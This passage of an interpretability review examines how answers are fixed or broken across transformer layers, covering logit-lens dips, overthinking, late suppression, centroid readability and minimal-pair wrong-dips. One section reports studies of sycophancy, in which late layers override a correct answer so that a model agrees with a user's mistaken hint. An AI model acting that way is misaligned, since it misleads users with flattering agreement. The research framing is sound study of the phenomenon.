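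The accuracy curves are identical with low and high turnover. With low turnover, layer 11 breaks 100 of the right answers (20%), and layer 12 restores them all and fixes 200 others. With high turnover, layer 11 breaks 60% of the right answers and fixes 40% of the wrong ones, then layer 12 breaks 25% and fixes 67%.

Even these counts don't show whether a layer is fixing answers that the previous layer broke. In the high-turnover history, 600 answers are wrong after layer 11. Layer 11 broke 300 of them, and the other 300 were already wrong after layer 10. Layer 12 fixes 400 of the 600, so it restores between 100 and 300 of the answers that layer 11 broke. To find the exact number, a researcher has to follow each question through layers 10, 11 and 12.

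High turnover can also come from random guessing. A readout that makes a new random choice among four options after every layer gets about 250 of the 1,000 questions right each time, but between one layer and the next it breaks about 188 answers and fixes about 188. So when accuracy is near chance, high turnover is expected even if the state contains no information about the answer.

The counts can rule out some versions of the correction view. In the low-turnover history, only 100 of the 300 answers that layer 12 fixes are ones that layer 11 broke. If layer 12 had fixed none of those 100, the jump could not be a repair of the dip.

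When a correct answer disappears and then returns, counts of fixes and breaks can't show whether the model corrected a mistake or the answer was only unreadable for a layer. A fix also doesn't imply that an earlier layer made a mistake. If the readout defaults to A until the model has worked out that the answer is C, the change from A to C counts as a fix. Replacing an early guess of a common word with the correct answer also counts as one.

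### Telling a dip from noise

A small dip may come from the particular questions in the test. The readout answers the same questions after both layers, so only the answers that change add to the uncertainty:

standard error of the change ≈ √(fixes + breaks) / number of questions

If a layer fixes 9 answers and breaks 15 on a set of 300 questions, accuracy falls by 6 answers, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is √24/300, or 1.6 points, so the dip is only slightly larger than the standard error. If each of the 24 changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. A 32-layer model also has 31 pairs of adjacent layers between which accuracy could dip, so a curve from 300 questions will often contain a dip like this by chance.

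The same 2-point dip is more convincing if it comes from 6 breaks and no fixes, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The accuracy curve looks the same in both cases. At an accuracy near 50%, someone who treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would calculate a standard error of about 4 points in both cases and would dismiss some real dips. The invented 10-point dip is convincing whether turnover is low (a standard error of 1.0 points) or high (2.2 points).

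### Counts from real models

*Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of how multilingual models recall facts, gives counts of this kind for 2,385 questions. It uses the logit lens to check whether the model has the right answer in English at a layer between 20 and 27, and compares this with whether the final answer is right. Two of its breakdowns end with the same number of right answers:

| Right midway | Lost by the end | Gained by the end | Right at the end |
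|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | 225 | 229 | 508 |
| 792 | 407 | 123 | 508 |

After the state with 504 right answers, the remaining layers barely change accuracy, which goes from 21.1% to 21.3%, although 454 answers switch between right and wrong. These layers break 45% of the right answers. After the state with 792 right answers, the remaining layers break 51% of the right answers and fix only 8% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 12 points with a standard error of 1 point, so the decline isn't noise.

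Much of the loss may be failed translation, where the model reaches the right answer but lacks the word for it in the target language. The midway answer counts if it is right in English, but the final one has to be in the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same order in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1: intermediate layers often have the right answer in another language, and the switch to the target language comes within the last three or four layers. *Paths Not Taken* also scores midway answers leniently. It counts a predicted token as right if it is any part of the answer, so a short fragment could match by luck.

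In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured fixes and breaks between every pair of adjacent layers in a different kind of language model, a masked diffusion model. This kind of model starts from a text made of blanks and fills them in over many passes, and it can use the words on both sides of a blank in each pass. The researchers ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct on ten GSM8K problems, with 64 passes for each. In the later layers, the fix rate rose more than the break rate, and the net effect became positive.

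Their rates are shares of all tokens, so they correspond to f·(1 − A) and b·A in the equation above. This makes them easy to subtract, but they don't show how likely a layer is to break an answer that is already right. If only 10% of tokens were right before a layer and it breaks 2% of all tokens, it has broken a fifth of the right ones.

A larger problem is that Zhong and colleagues scored each layer against the text that the model eventually wrote, whether or not it was correct. The last layers produce that text, so this scoring partly guarantees a net gain across the layers. A layer that replaced a correct sum with the wrong one the model eventually wrote would count as fixing the answer. Their layer-removal experiments are a better guide because they used the true answers. The full model solved 70% of the ten problems, compared with an average of 60.9% with one layer missing and 28.8%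 with four neighbouring layers missing. Ten problems is a very small sample, but the results suggest that most layers in this model help.

### Layers that break correct arithmetic

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, counted how often a layer turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They found that language models represent numbers as combinations of waves of different frequencies, and they used a probe designed for this format to read the result of a calculation from each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. For all four basic operations, the result tended to get closer to the true one in later layers, but some layers moved it further away. In division, layer 5 broke a correct result from the previous layer in over 10% of cases.

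When the model's final answer was wrong, the probe had often found the right result at an earlier layer. This was true of 94.4% of the errors in division, 56.8% in subtraction and 26.3% in multiplication. The division figure overstates how often the model reaches the right answer and then loses it, because the probe needed to be right at only one of 28 layers. A probe that was right by luck 5% of the time, independently at each layer, would be right at least once on 76% of questions. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so luck has a smaller effect than this, but it still inflates the figure. Štefánik and colleagues add that the probe read very few correct results from the lower layers in absolute terms, which makes the figure for layer 5 hard to interpret.

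They then tested whether the layers that broke the most results were lowering accuracy. For multiplication and for division, they removed each of the top three layers, one at a time. Accuracy improved in four of the six cases. In multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, but the other two removals didn't help. In division, all three removals cut errors, by between 27% and 64%. A high break count therefore doesn't reliably identify a harmful layer.

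An improvement after removal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a layer often helps on some task. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed each layer of a model in turn, kept the removal that gave the best accuracy on a given task, and repeated the process. Across five models and nine tasks, the best reduced version matched or beat the full model. The gain was often small, such as 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder ARC questions. But on a difficult selection of GSM8K problems, the same model went from 39% to 59% with a single layer removed. That gain is too large to be noise in a test of reasonable size, since even if every answer had changed, the standard error with 500 questions would be only 4.5 points.

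The model writes many tokens to solve a GSM8K problem, and the layer is missing for all of them, so the model may have set out its working differently. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the layer had been breaking a fifth of the answers. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) also reports that removing particular layers improves performance on some tasks, in models that process both images and text.

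*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for ways of skipping or repeating layers that would correct a model's wrong answers, and found one for over 60% of the questions the model had missed. This is weak evidence that layers do harm, because the search could try many arrangements for each question. Ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time.

### Late suppression in letter counting

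Language models are bad at counting the letters in a word, and late layers may be partly responsible. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, a linear probe on the word's last token could recover the count with more than 80% accuracy for words it had not been trained on. It could do so whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

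To find where the right answer was lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 questions that a model got wrong. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 points at the second-last layer's MLP, 9 points at the last layer's attention and 8 points at its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth came from the last MLP, at 7.5 points. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed much the same pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the correct count in favour of a simple default. Qwen mostly answers "1" whatever the word, and Llama spreads its answers almost evenly.

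Their choice of questions may make the last layers look worse than they are. They included only questions that the model ended up getting wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end, and they left out any answer that the last layers fixed. If Qwen's last layer pushes towards "1" on every question, it helps on the one-third of questions where the count is 1.

The probe results also overstate what the model had available when it answered. The model answers from the end of the prompt, where the probe on Qwen2.5-3B did clearly worse than at the end of the word, staying below 80%. Some of the information is lost between the two positions. The model's output step may never have ranked the right count first based on what remains, in which case the last layers had no right answer to break.

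Activation patching gives some support for suppression. When Datta and colleagues patched one attention head in Qwen's last layer with its output from an intact run, the right answer became less likely. But they were trying to locate the failure rather than repair it, so they leave open whether the models would count better without these late components.

### Overthinking

Research on late layers that turn right answers into wrong ones goes back to Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models a series of labelled examples and then a new text to classify. In some prompts they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review, say, was labelled "negative". Under the logit lens, accuracy was much the same with correct and swapped labels until a "critical layer", after which it rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, which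 has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They called the decline overthinking, a term from earlier work on stopping a neural network's computation before its last layer. Like the late declines in probe accuracy, it isn't a dip, because accuracy doesn't recover afterwards.

They confirmed the effect by removing the late layers and measuring average accuracy over 14 datasets:

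| Model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J's 10-point gain is much larger than that, but the gains in the other two models are too small to judge without knowing how many individual answers changed. A shared default answer probably doesn't explain the gains, because Halawi and colleagues adjusted for how probable each label was across the dataset.

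Most of the effect in GPT-J came from attention. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.6%, while removing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Five heads, identified using a toy task, attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing these five narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets and barely reduced accuracy with correct labels.

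Whether this counts as harm depends on which labels are treated as correct. When the examples in the prompt had swapped labels, the models increasingly gave the swapped label. The late heads therefore break right answers if we score by the true labels, but fix wrong ones if we score by the pattern in the prompt.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) also found overthinking in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When the prompt contained misleading examples, letting the models answer from an intermediate layer once they were confident enough usually worked better than running every layer. The method let a model stop only in the second half of its layers, because early layers were often highly confident in wrong answers.

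Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken view. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a wrong hint attributed to a doctor. Under the logit lens, the hinted answer permanently overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found signs that late layers override a correct answer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the three models it compared.

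In some cases, the later layers may have no right answer to override. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used activation patching and found that the user's opinion began to affect the result at around layer 12, while the model retrieved the answer only from layer 17 onwards. If the opinion is already present when retrieval begins, it could steer the model to the wrong answer from the start.

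### Do later layers repair on balance?

On most tasks, later layers repair answers in the limited sense that they fix more than they break. Accuracy is usually far higher in the last layer than in the early ones, which can only happen if fixes outnumber breaks along the way. The arithmetic results also support this, since the number in the model's state tends to get closer to the true result with depth. It is much less certain how many right answers are lost along the way. The multilingual counts suggest that it can be around half, but they include translation failures.

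The evidence that late layers destroy a usable answer is clearest for misleading prompts, where removing a few late attention heads recovers many of the lost answers. Without a misleading prompt, the strongest evidence comes from division, where removing the suspect layers reduced errors every time, though in only one small model. The evidence is weaker for letter counting and for answers in less common languages.

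In several of these tasks, the harm seems to come from behaviour that is normally useful. Copying the labels of earlier examples works well when those labels are right, and accepting a doctor's hint would usually work too. A model also has to switch to the language of the reply, even when it can't produce the right word. Late layers that learned these habits would fix more answers than they break on ordinary text, but break more than they fix on tests designed to make the habits fail.

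None of these studies reports fixes and breaks against true answers at a large jump in a standard language model. It is therefore still unknown whether layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy jumps, fixes 57% of the wrong answers and keeps the right ones, or changes most of the answers, fixing some and breaking others.

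## What happens at a jump: an answer arriving or a mistake being repaired

Accuracy can jump at a layer because the layer replaces wrong answers with right ones, or because right and wrong answers both first appear there. Telling these apart requires tracking the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Shailesh Rana, an independent researcher, tracked both in *The Shape of Wisdom*, which reports the rise in accuracy from 32% to 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

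### Grouping questions by the answer given

Rana took 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose them so that the same 62 answers recurred: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. A typical question is "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Rana asked four models each question in up to three wordings and recorded each model's state at the last position of the prompt after every layer.

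For each answer and each layer, Rana then averaged the states of all the questions to which the model gave that answer. The average is the answer's centroid. A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid of Chile. Half of the people, towns and other subjects supplied the centroids, and the other half supplied the test questions. The measure is

readability = share of test questions whose state lies nearest the centroid of the answer the model goes on to give

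The comparison includes only answers of the same kind, so a question about a country has at most 24 candidates. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the 128 main directions of the states to equal variance, because a few dimensions with very large values would otherwise determine every distance.

| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at the jump | Peak | Final accuracy |
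|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% | 48% |

The jump comes between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Readability differs from accuracy, as the last column shows. Llama-3.1-8B reaches 71% readability at layer 15 but eventually answers only 63% of the plainly worded questions correctly. The minimum fix rate of 57% calculated earlier therefore applies to states that didn't yet match the model's own eventual answer, not to wrong answers.

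Two controls provide baselines for readability. When Rana credited each question with the answer to a different, randomly chosen question of the same kind, readability was 6–8%. When a vector built from the question's spelling replaced the model's state, it was 11–18%, since a Japanese-sounding name, for example, is a clue to the answer. Readability before the jump was higher than both, at 20–55%. Rana suggests that the model has by then brought in what it knows about the subject's name but hasn't yet retrieved the fact. Just before the jump, readability was 28–35% in all four models, so in at least one it had fallen by about 20 points from an earlier layer. That would count as a dip, though Rana doesn't discuss it as such.

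The jump is hard to attribute to the kind of readout fault that affects the logit lens, because the centroids are fitted afresh at every layer and don't use the output vocabulary. It also doesn't depend on the rescaling. Rana measured the distance between centroids, relative to the scatter of questions around them, in the unscaled states. This ratio grows 16- to 25-fold through the network. On a log scale, the two steps into and out of the jump layer account for 16–32% of the growth, compared with 5–13% if growth were even across layers. The change is concentrated at the jump, but the ratio keeps rising for about ten more layers. Readability makes the change look more abrupt because it depends only on which centroid is nearest.

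Rana contrasts this with earlier work on networks trained directly as classifiers, which separate their classes by a roughly constant factor at each layer and show no jump. Depth therefore doesn't produce a jump in every network. The size of the jump also varies with the kind of fact. Readability rose by 41–52 points for countries, cities and languages but by only 7–19 for sports. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they also have at most ten candidates and a single type of question, so Rana can't tell which difference matters. If all recalled facts appeared at one layer, sports should show a comparable jump. Their smaller jump is the main reason to doubt that the result extends beyond short answers from a fixed list. The four models are also fairly small, and nobody else appears to have repeated the study.

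### Wrong answers at the jump

A rise in readability could still include repaired mistakes. Suppose a state is nearest Chile before layer 15 and nearest Argentina after it, and the model correctly answers "Argentina". Readability rises, and layer 15 may have corrected a mistake. But if the model wrongly answers "Chile" and its state first becomes nearest Chile at layer 15, readability rises by the same amount and nothing has been repaired. So it matters whether wrong answers become readable at the same layer as correct ones.

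Rana doesn't plot right and wrong answers separately. The best evidence comes from questions on which two models disagree, where at most one can be right. For example, if Llama answers "Chile" and Qwen answers "Argentina", Llama's state should lie closer to Llama's centroid for Chile than to its centroid for Argentina, and the reverse should hold for Qwen. At the jump layer, states passed this test on 66–88% of such questions, where chance is 50%. The upper end of that range is persuasive, but the lower end is less so, because the rate would be 75% if half of the answers were right and always passed while the wrong ones passed only by chance. A separate curve for wrong answers would remove the doubt, and Rana has already recorded the states needed to plot it.

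Further evidence comes from ranking the centroids by their distance from the state at the jump layer. Rana divided the wrong answers into near misses, where the model picks the right option when the question is multiple choice, and gaps, where it doesn't. In the gaps, the right answer's centroid had a median rank between 4 and 8, depending on the model, so the state was typically nearer to several wrong answers. In the near misses, the median rank was 1 or 2. Where it was 1, the right answer's centroid was the nearest in at least half of the near misses, yet the model gave a different answer. Later layers may have replaced those right answers. The readout may also have been wrong, since it still misidentifies 17–33% of answers at that layer.

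This counts against treating a jump as a repair in itself. The layer puts an answer at the last position, and whether that answer is right seems to depend largely on what the model has retrieved. For some questions, the model may still correct a wrong answer at the same layer. To find them, a researcher would have to look for states that were firmly near one wrong centroid before that layer and then moved away from it.

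### Moving a state to another answer

To learn whether the model uses the answer that can be read from its state, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly, between 121 and 233 per model, and changed the state at a single layer:

moved state = state + (centroid of the right answer − centroid of the given answer)

If the model had output "Chile" instead of the correct "Argentina", Rana subtracted that layer's centroid for Chile, added the one for Argentina, and let the remaining layers run. Before the jump, these shifts produced the right answer in 0–1% of cases. At 90% depth, they produced it in 97% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random shifts of the same length changed the answer in 14–34% of cases but produced the right one in only 2–4%.

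The researcher supplies the right answer for these moves, so they don't show that the model corrects itself. The moves also work almost as well for other answers. Moving a state towards a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer in 82–95% of cases.

Centroids are farther apart at later depths, so the late moves were also much larger, at 42–49% of the state's length compared with 3–5% near the start. Such a large change near the output might insert the answer directly, so Rana compared moves of similar size on either side of the jump. At the last depth tested before the jump, a full move of 5–8% of the state's length corrected 0–1% of the wrong answers. At the first depth tested at or after the jump, a half move of 6–8% corrected 4–16%. The effect was modest but appeared in all four models.

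In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the moves made before the jump. A move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the jump layer, but at most 2% at earlier layers. A 44% move at those earlier layers still corrected at most 4%, no better than a random move. These large moves changed up to 28% of the model's replies, but almost never to the right answer.

Rana's suggested explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so "overwrites" has to mean that the arriving answer outweighs the earlier addition or cancels it. Alternatively, later layers might cancel the added content because it doesn't fit the context, as the correction view would predict. A third possibility is that the early moves point in the wrong direction. Before the jump,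 the centroids of Chile and Argentina may differ mainly in what kinds of names the questions contain, and adding that difference wouldn't add an answer. One could check this by taking the difference between the centroids at the jump layer and adding it a layer or two earlier. If that changed the answers, the direction was the problem.

### How a recalled fact reaches the last position

Earlier work also supports the idea that a fact arrives from another position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J correctly continue with "Apple". Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Each block covered a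 window of nine layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

1. Early layers, mainly their MLP parts, gather many facts about the subject at its last token.
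2. Attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pull the matching fact out of the subject's state.

They then decoded what each attention layer wrote at the last position. For 68.2% of queries in GPT-2, at least one layer wrote a vector whose top token was the final answer, and on average about two layers did. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share of such queries fell to 30.2%. Such a narrow band of layers could produce an abrupt jump if most questions use the same ones.

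The answer is still unfinished when attention moves it from the subject's position. Decoded at that position, it ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, and attention raised it to first. The layer at a jump may therefore select the answer as well as move it. This fits the staged view better than the readout view, on which the answer should already have been complete.

Later studies complicate the first and third steps. On the first step, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that early MLPs at the subject mattered most in the GPT and Llama families, while early attention mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. These models differ in where they build up facts about the subject, but Rana's Qwen model still jumps in a single layer, as the others do. On the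 third step, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises recent work in which several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the last position, each add something to the answer. Their sum can still make readability jump suddenly when it moves the state closer to one centroid than to the rest.

Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so their work doesn't show whether models produce wrong ones the same way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual queries and examined the errors too. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly say that Obama studied there and wrongly say that he was born there. Errors of this type depended on the same parts of the computation as correct answers: the subject's state in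 early layers, attention from the last position in middle layers, and the last position's state in later layers.

This evidence is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues also used attention blocking to select these errors. They counted an error as driven by association if blocking attention to the subject changed the output more than it did for the average right answer. The interventions on the states themselves don't depend on that selection and gave the same result. But only 1,406 of the 8,787 errors in Llama met this criterion. The other 84% relied less on the subject, mostly because the model had little information about it, and it is much less clear what reaches the last position in those cases. It may be a plausible city or country predicted from the rest of the question.

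### An experiment to check whether the answer arrives

Nobody has yet combined attention blocking with Rana's centroids, although the two would fit together easily. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the jump comes at layer 15, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Record readability after every layer in a normal run, separately for right and wrong answers.
2. Run the same questions again, and stop the last position from attending to any earlier position in layers 14 to 16.
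3. Repeat this while blocking only the subject's tokens, to see whether the answer comes straight from there or by way of later words in the question.
4. Repeat it with equally wide windows elsewhere in the network, as a control.

If the answer arrives at layer 15, readability should stay near 32% throughout the blocked layers for both right and wrong answers. It might then rise at layer 17 if attention there can still retrieve the answer. If the MLP at the last position computes the answer from information already present, the jump should stay at the same layer.

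A repair might also need attention, since the layer may need information from the context to reject a candidate answer. Blocking attention could therefore prevent a repair as well as an arrival. The state after blocking would distinguish the two, because it should lie close to one particular wrong answer if a repair was due, and close to none if the answer had yet to arrive.

The same set-up would test Rana's explanation that the early moves failed because an arriving answer overwrote them. If that is right, the moves should start to work once the block keeps that answer out.

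He, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for the design in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They asked Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, to repeat a name from the prompt, and controlled which layers could attend to it. In one test, they allowed attention to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network, but often did when it was in the second half. The layers that mattered formed two groups, one around layer 20 and one near the end, so even simple copying isn't confined to a single layer.

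Two details of their method would carry over. He and colleagues set the blocked attention weights to zero after the softmax step, which leaves the weights on all other tokens unchanged. Geva and colleagues blocked before that step, which makes the last position attend more to everything else and can itself cause damage. He and colleagues also found that when the words around the name could no longer attend to it, the model often failed to copy the name exactly, giving "George" for "Orwell", for instance, even though the last position could still attend to it. Blocking attention from the last position alone may therefore miss part of the route the information takes. However, their task was to copy a name from the prompt, and recalling a fact may use different layers.

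### Do harder questions jump later?

If a model answers in stages that build on one another, a question that needs more steps should keep it busy for longer, and its jump should come at a deeper layer. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and didn't find it. They used competition mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and questions that chain together several facts, with 20 examples per level. For each example they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e:

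depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. If layer 10 mattered three times as much as layer 30, the score would be 15. The score stayed flat as the problems got harder.

In another test on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the network the model keeps using that token. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards. The model used the numbers needed for later steps no deeper than the other numbers. If it worked through the steps in order, it should have used them deeper. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture doesn't prevent this.

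Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's eventual token ranked top, and came to a different conclusion. Single-token answers to factual questions reached the top rank at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. When the answer had several tokens, the first didn't reach the top rank until about layer 25, but later tokens reached it earlier. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average layers were about 27, 20 and 12. In ordinary text, function words such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20.

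The figures for function words are weak evidence about difficulty. The tuned lens is biased towards very common tokens in early layers, so when the right word is "the", it will appear early whether or not the model has computed it from the context. The figures for facts are more convincing, because predicting "City" after "New York" is easier than predicting "New York". Even so, answers of several tokens tend to be rarer names, and rarity alone might delay them. Gupta and colleagues also included only facts that the models recalled correctly.

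The most careful test so far is in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). It uses short generated family stories that require the model to combine 2 to 10 relationships. A two-step story says that Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then asks what Elizabeth is to Michael. Every answer is a single token, such as "daughter", and there are 100 stories for each number of steps.

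Under the logit lens, accuracy in most of the smaller models began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Composed stages would produce this difference, but a model that refines its answer gradually, or has more wrong candidates to remove, would also take longer on a hard story.

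Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to see when information about one relationship reaches the last position. In stories about brothers and sisters, the information began to arrive earlier when the story was longer. With longer stories, the model seems to start gathering information sooner and reach an answer later. But the information didn't arrive earlier in longer stories with more varied relationships, and each comparison used at most 30 examples.

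The effect was clearer after the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories. Accuracy then rose at deeper layers for longer stories than for shorter ones. It didn't follow this pattern when they adjusted only the attention weights with LoRA, a lighter training method, although patching showed that these models also used more layers to combine information from longer stories. The LoRA-trained models could handle stories of 11 to 15 steps, while the fully retrained models did worse on them. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use all its layers for 10 steps has no layers left for additional steps.

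These studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The depth score measures a layer's effect on later tokens, averaged over a long answer, so a layer that only helps to choose the current token barely affects the score. The score could stay the same even if a hard question delayed the answer from layer 15 to layer 20 at the position where the model gives it. Gupta and colleagues measured when a token becomes readable, but they compared different kinds of token rather than easier and harder versions of the same kind of question. Only the tests with family stories vary the number of steps and follow the answer at a single position. They give limited support to the staged view, in some larger models and on one artificial task.

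None of this evidence shows whether a hard question has one late jump or several smaller ones. Rana's method could test that with two-step questions, such as which language people speak in the country where a given film was made. If the model answers in two steps, the state should settle near the right country at one layer and near the language at a later one. The first step may happen at the film's name rather than at the last position.

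## What the model holds during a dip: a wrong answer or an unfinished one

During a dip, the readout gives wrong answers to questions that the model later answers correctly. The model might have settled on a wrong answer that later layers had to remove, or it might have been partway through working out the right one. Deng, an independent researcher, studied such cases in *Wrong Before Right* (July 2026). Deng calls a mid-network preference for the wrong answer the "wrong-dip" and concludes that late layers rescue the answer.

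### Measuring a preference for the wrong answer

Deng used minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical prompts with opposite right answers. One set has 278 pairs that involve negation or a changed value. Another has 200 pairs about who did what to whom, a task known as role binding. Here is an invented pair with two possible answers, "on" and "off":

- Prompt A: "The switch is not on, so it is" (right answer: "off")
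- Prompt B: "The switch is not off, so it is" (right answer: "on")

Let the margin be the score of "off" minus the score of "on". It should be positive for A and negative for B. Deng subtracts one margin from the other after every layer, a method called difference-in-differences:

difference = margin in A − margin in B

| | Margin in A | Margin in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the network | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
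| Final layer | +3 | −2 | +5 |

In the middle of the network, the readout wrongly favors the word in the prompt both times. The difference is −0.8, so the wrong-dip is 0.8. By the final layer, the difference is +5 and both answers are right.

The subtraction removes any preference that the two prompts share. If the readout gave "off" an extra point on every question, the middle margins would be +0.5 and +1.3, and the difference would still be −0.8. A shared default, like the bias towards option A on multiple-choice tests, therefore can't produce a wrong-dip. But a negative difference guarantees only that at least one of the two readouts is wrong. With the extra point, for example, the readout would get prompt A right.

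### Checking the readout

The logit lens alone could produce a wrong-dip if the middle layers stored the answer in a direction that the output step reads backwards. Deng checked for this with two tuned lenses and with transplants modelled on patchscopes. In a transplant, the model's own later layers decode the middle state in a second run. The transplants covered 17 models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

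In Llama-3-8B, the wrong-dip was 0.72 under the logit lens but only 0.023 with transplants, so the lens overstated it about thirtyfold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dip was still about 0.30 with transplants. Deng concludes that nobody should compare model families with the raw logit lens.

As with any patchscope, the later layers of the second run may complete an unfinished answer. This would shrink a wrong-dip, so the dips that remain in Qwen are more convincing. But it also means that Llama's middle states may have held only what the later layers needed to produce the right answer, rather than the finished answer itself.

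### Which models and tasks have a wrong-dip

Deng compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further as assistants. In the Qwen2.5 family, this post-training barely changed the dip in the two smallest models. It made the dip larger in models with 3 billion parameters or more, with the greatest effect, 9.7 standard errors, at 32 billion. In Llama-3-8B, post-training made the dip smaller, though by only 2.3 standard errors, and Mistral-7B fell in between. The newer Qwen3-8B looked more like Llama than Qwen2.5, but this difference could be chance. So the dip seems to depend on how developers train a model, and it doesn't simply fade as models grow.

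The size of the dip also depends on the task. With transplants, dips were three to six times as large on role binding as on negation (0.47 against 0.16 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.29 against 0.05 in Llama). Llama therefore has a clear wrong-dip too, but mostly on questions about roles.

### Turning down the last layers

If late layers recover the right answer after a dip, weakening them should do the most harm on questions with the largest dips. Deng weakened the last 15% of layers and counted how many right answers became wrong. On role binding, this happened on 29.3% of the high-dip questions and 3.4% of the low-dip ones.

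Compression gave a similar result. Deng tried several methods that make a model cheaper to run by removing part of its structure. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one that keeps only its strongest patterns, block dropping deletes whole layers, and structured pruning deletes whole channels within layers. Under these methods, high-dip questions were three to seven times as likely to flip as low-dip ones. Deng found the same tendency on short stories written in more natural language.

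Under quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, whether an answer flipped was, by contrast, barely correlated with the dip (0.06 to 0.12). The intact model's final margin predicted flips better, with correlations of −0.30 to −0.35. This suggests that high-dip questions are not simply hard ones that the model only just gets right, since those should also have flipped more often under quantization.

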